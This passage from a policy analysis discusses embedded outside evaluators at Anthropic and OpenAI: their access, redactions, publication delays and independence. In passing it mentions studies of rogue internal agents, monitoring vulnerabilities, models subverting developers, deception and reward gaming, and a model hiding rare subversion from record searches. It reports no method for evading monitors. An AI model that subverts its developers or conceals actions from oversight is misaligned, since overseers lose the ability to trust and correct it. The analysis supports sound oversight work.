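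The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

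The reviewers knew more than the public and trusted the safeguards less. This is useful because a reviewer who had seen only the public version would have been too reassured. But the review didn't test embedding, so it can't show whether months among Anthropic's staff would have resolved the doubts or added to them.

METR's high-access study of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, is a better test. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

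METR could also compare Anthropic's private report with the published version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public report in August that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

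The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so this is a mild case of a developer making its findings sound more reassuring than they were. Still, this kind of difference determines how much readers can rely on a published self-assessment. METR needed the private document to find it, and another month of testing the model would not have uncovered it.

METR writes that, even with this access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and the developer were very unsure what to make of it overall.

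### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four evaluators are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI systems) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). The table compares these arrangements with the earlier ones. A dash means no figure is available.

| Evaluator and developer | Time | Outside staff | Subject | Results by early December 2026 |
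|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | 16 Feb to 16 Mar 2026 | – | Rogue deployments by internal agents | Joint report in May |
| METR at Anthropic | Three weeks, March 2026 | 1 | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Several unknown vulnerabilities found |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Six days, July and August 2026 | – | The Hugging Face incident | Report with stated limits |
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing, announced October 2026 | 6 | Risk assessments | High-access study in November |
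| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | 6 | Subversion of developers by models | Two reports planned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | – | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Public findings planned |
| METR at OpenAI | – | – | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then probably monitoring | Two assessments planned |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | Model internals during training | Findings to appear as work proceeds |

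Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most ambitious of the four. Apollo's team will examine the four claims about subversion, starting with whether training encouraged it. For that stage, OpenAI agreed to provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to the training, and conversations with researchers. The team will have four months, about 40 times as long as Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra, but will not spend all of it on one model.

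METR's first assessment concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can choose what to look for in that run and sample its checkpoints.

Under the plan in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will review how well OpenAI's alignment tests measure deception, manipulation and reward gaming, rather than run a competing set of tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models.

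It is too early to judge any of these pilots. Counting from the announcement on 13 November, Transluce's six weeks would end on 25 December at the earliest, and Apollo's four months would end in mid-March 2027.

### The comparison with in-house teams

Giving outside evaluators months of access removes much of the in-house team's head start in calendar time. In the earlier example, an in-house team had 60 days with a model and an outside evaluator had eight. An outside evaluator who can use each checkpoint as employees do also has 60 days. The comparison then no longer depends on how useful a day with an early checkpoint is, because both sides have the same ones.

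Hours worked are then easier to compare than calendar time. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will work roughly 500 person-days, or about 4,000 hours. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview took "many hundreds of hours". Although the figures come from different companies, and Apollo's covers a programme of research rather than one model, they suggest that an outside team of this size can do as much dedicated work on a question as some in-house teams have.

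Employees still have evidence from daily use, and Apollo thinks outsiders can't match employees' knowledge of their own training runs. Embedded evaluators can narrow the gap by reading logs, attending meetings and questioning staff.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between fixed stays, flexible stays that last until the evaluators have answered agreed questions, and continuous access. A fixed stay is easier to plan and so easier for a developer to accept. But nobody knows at the outset how long the work will take. The visit planned for two days, for example, took six. Evaluators may also avoid following an unexpected lead if it would make them miss the deadline. After they leave, the developer's staff can start using new models and tools without any outside check. For these reasons, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, with detailed public reports at least every three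 months.

Of the arrangements with a published length, only Anthropic's is meant to be continuous. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a preview of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra within 19 weeks. At that pace, Apollo's stay could span two new releases but end before the third, leaving it unexamined.

Embedding evaluators could also reduce testing before launches. Few organisations are qualified for this work, and Charnock and colleagues expect that some may have to take staff off pre-release evaluations to do it. Developers still relying on a one-week window would then lose some testing to those with long-term evaluators.

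### Scoped access and Altman's promise

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. OpenAI gives each evaluator "some of the same internal resources" as its own researchers, and which ones depends on the assessment.

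Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. He accepts that it may satisfy the White House Accord, and notes that OpenAI cited the Accord and not Altman's promise. But he welcomes the pilot, because nobody forced OpenAI to run it and he thinks the evaluators and their questions are good. He hopes it will lead to fuller access.

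OpenAI can fairly defend limits on evaluators' access in principle. Few employees can see everything, and access to secrets that an assessment does not need creates a risk for no benefit. The critics' own standard also limits access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for access equal to that of highly privileged employees "for the purposes of their evaluations".

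The disagreement is about who sets the limits of an evaluation and what happens when a lead goes beyond them. The letter compares evaluators with the senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share. At OpenAI, METR chooses its own priorities, but only within one training run. If it found signs that a problem had begun in an earlier run, it would need a new agreement to investigate that run, whereas an employee doing the same job could presumably ask a colleague.

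### Redactions, delays and attestations

Developers have kept much of their control over evidence, though they have given up some control over evaluators' conclusions. In the high-access study, Anthropic decided what to redact, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

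That is a serious reason, because publishing how a leading company speeds up its research could speed up everyone else's, which would defeat the purpose of a study about that danger. Anthropic also says that some safety information would help malicious actors. Its answer is to let evaluators see the evidence and tell the public their conclusions. This works only as far as the public trusts the evaluators.

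Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that such trust is a good basis for safety standards. She argues that the study of how people could lose control of AI is too new to have settled methods for auditors to apply, and that companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Financial auditors can keep a client's books confidential because others know roughly what they checked. If AI evaluators are still inventing their methods, other researchers need the evidence to judge whether those methods are good.

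Apollo's terms at OpenAI deal with part of this problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removals because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions, and its reports will list questions it could not assess. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

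Developers can also influence when findings are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw, because publishing immediately would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that bears on whether to release a model, since a delay of a few weeks could push publication past the launch. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow only a time-limited redaction process, and only to protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property. It also wants evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board, so that someone with authority can hear a finding before the public does.

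### Whether access produces evidence

METR and Redwood got inside OpenAI but could not query the model they were investigating. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes their situation well. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations, Apollo's own field, "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. To address this, it proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. That partly answers Cotra's complaint that such claims seldom exist. The pilot at OpenAI will show whether Apollo can reach a clear verdict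 on the four claims it has chosen. The claim "never attempted subversion" will be especially hard to establish, since a search of even a very large set of records can miss an event that was rare or that the model hid.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can act as a check at all, arguing that it has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. Months of working inside a developer are likely to strengthen such ties.

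SE Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports. That change answers some of the complaint about authority, and a captive evaluator would be unlikely to make METR's November finding about the early-warning threshold. But METR has no power to stop a release, and six people cannot examine everything a frontier developer does.

The AI Evaluator Forum asks for several evaluators, which would help with both independence and numbers. OpenAI's four evaluators come closest to this, though their subjects overlap only partly and their independence varies. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Charnock and colleagues suggest adopting a US banking rule that makes certain senior examiners wait a year before taking paid work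 from a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols already include cooling-off periods and disclosures of conflicts.
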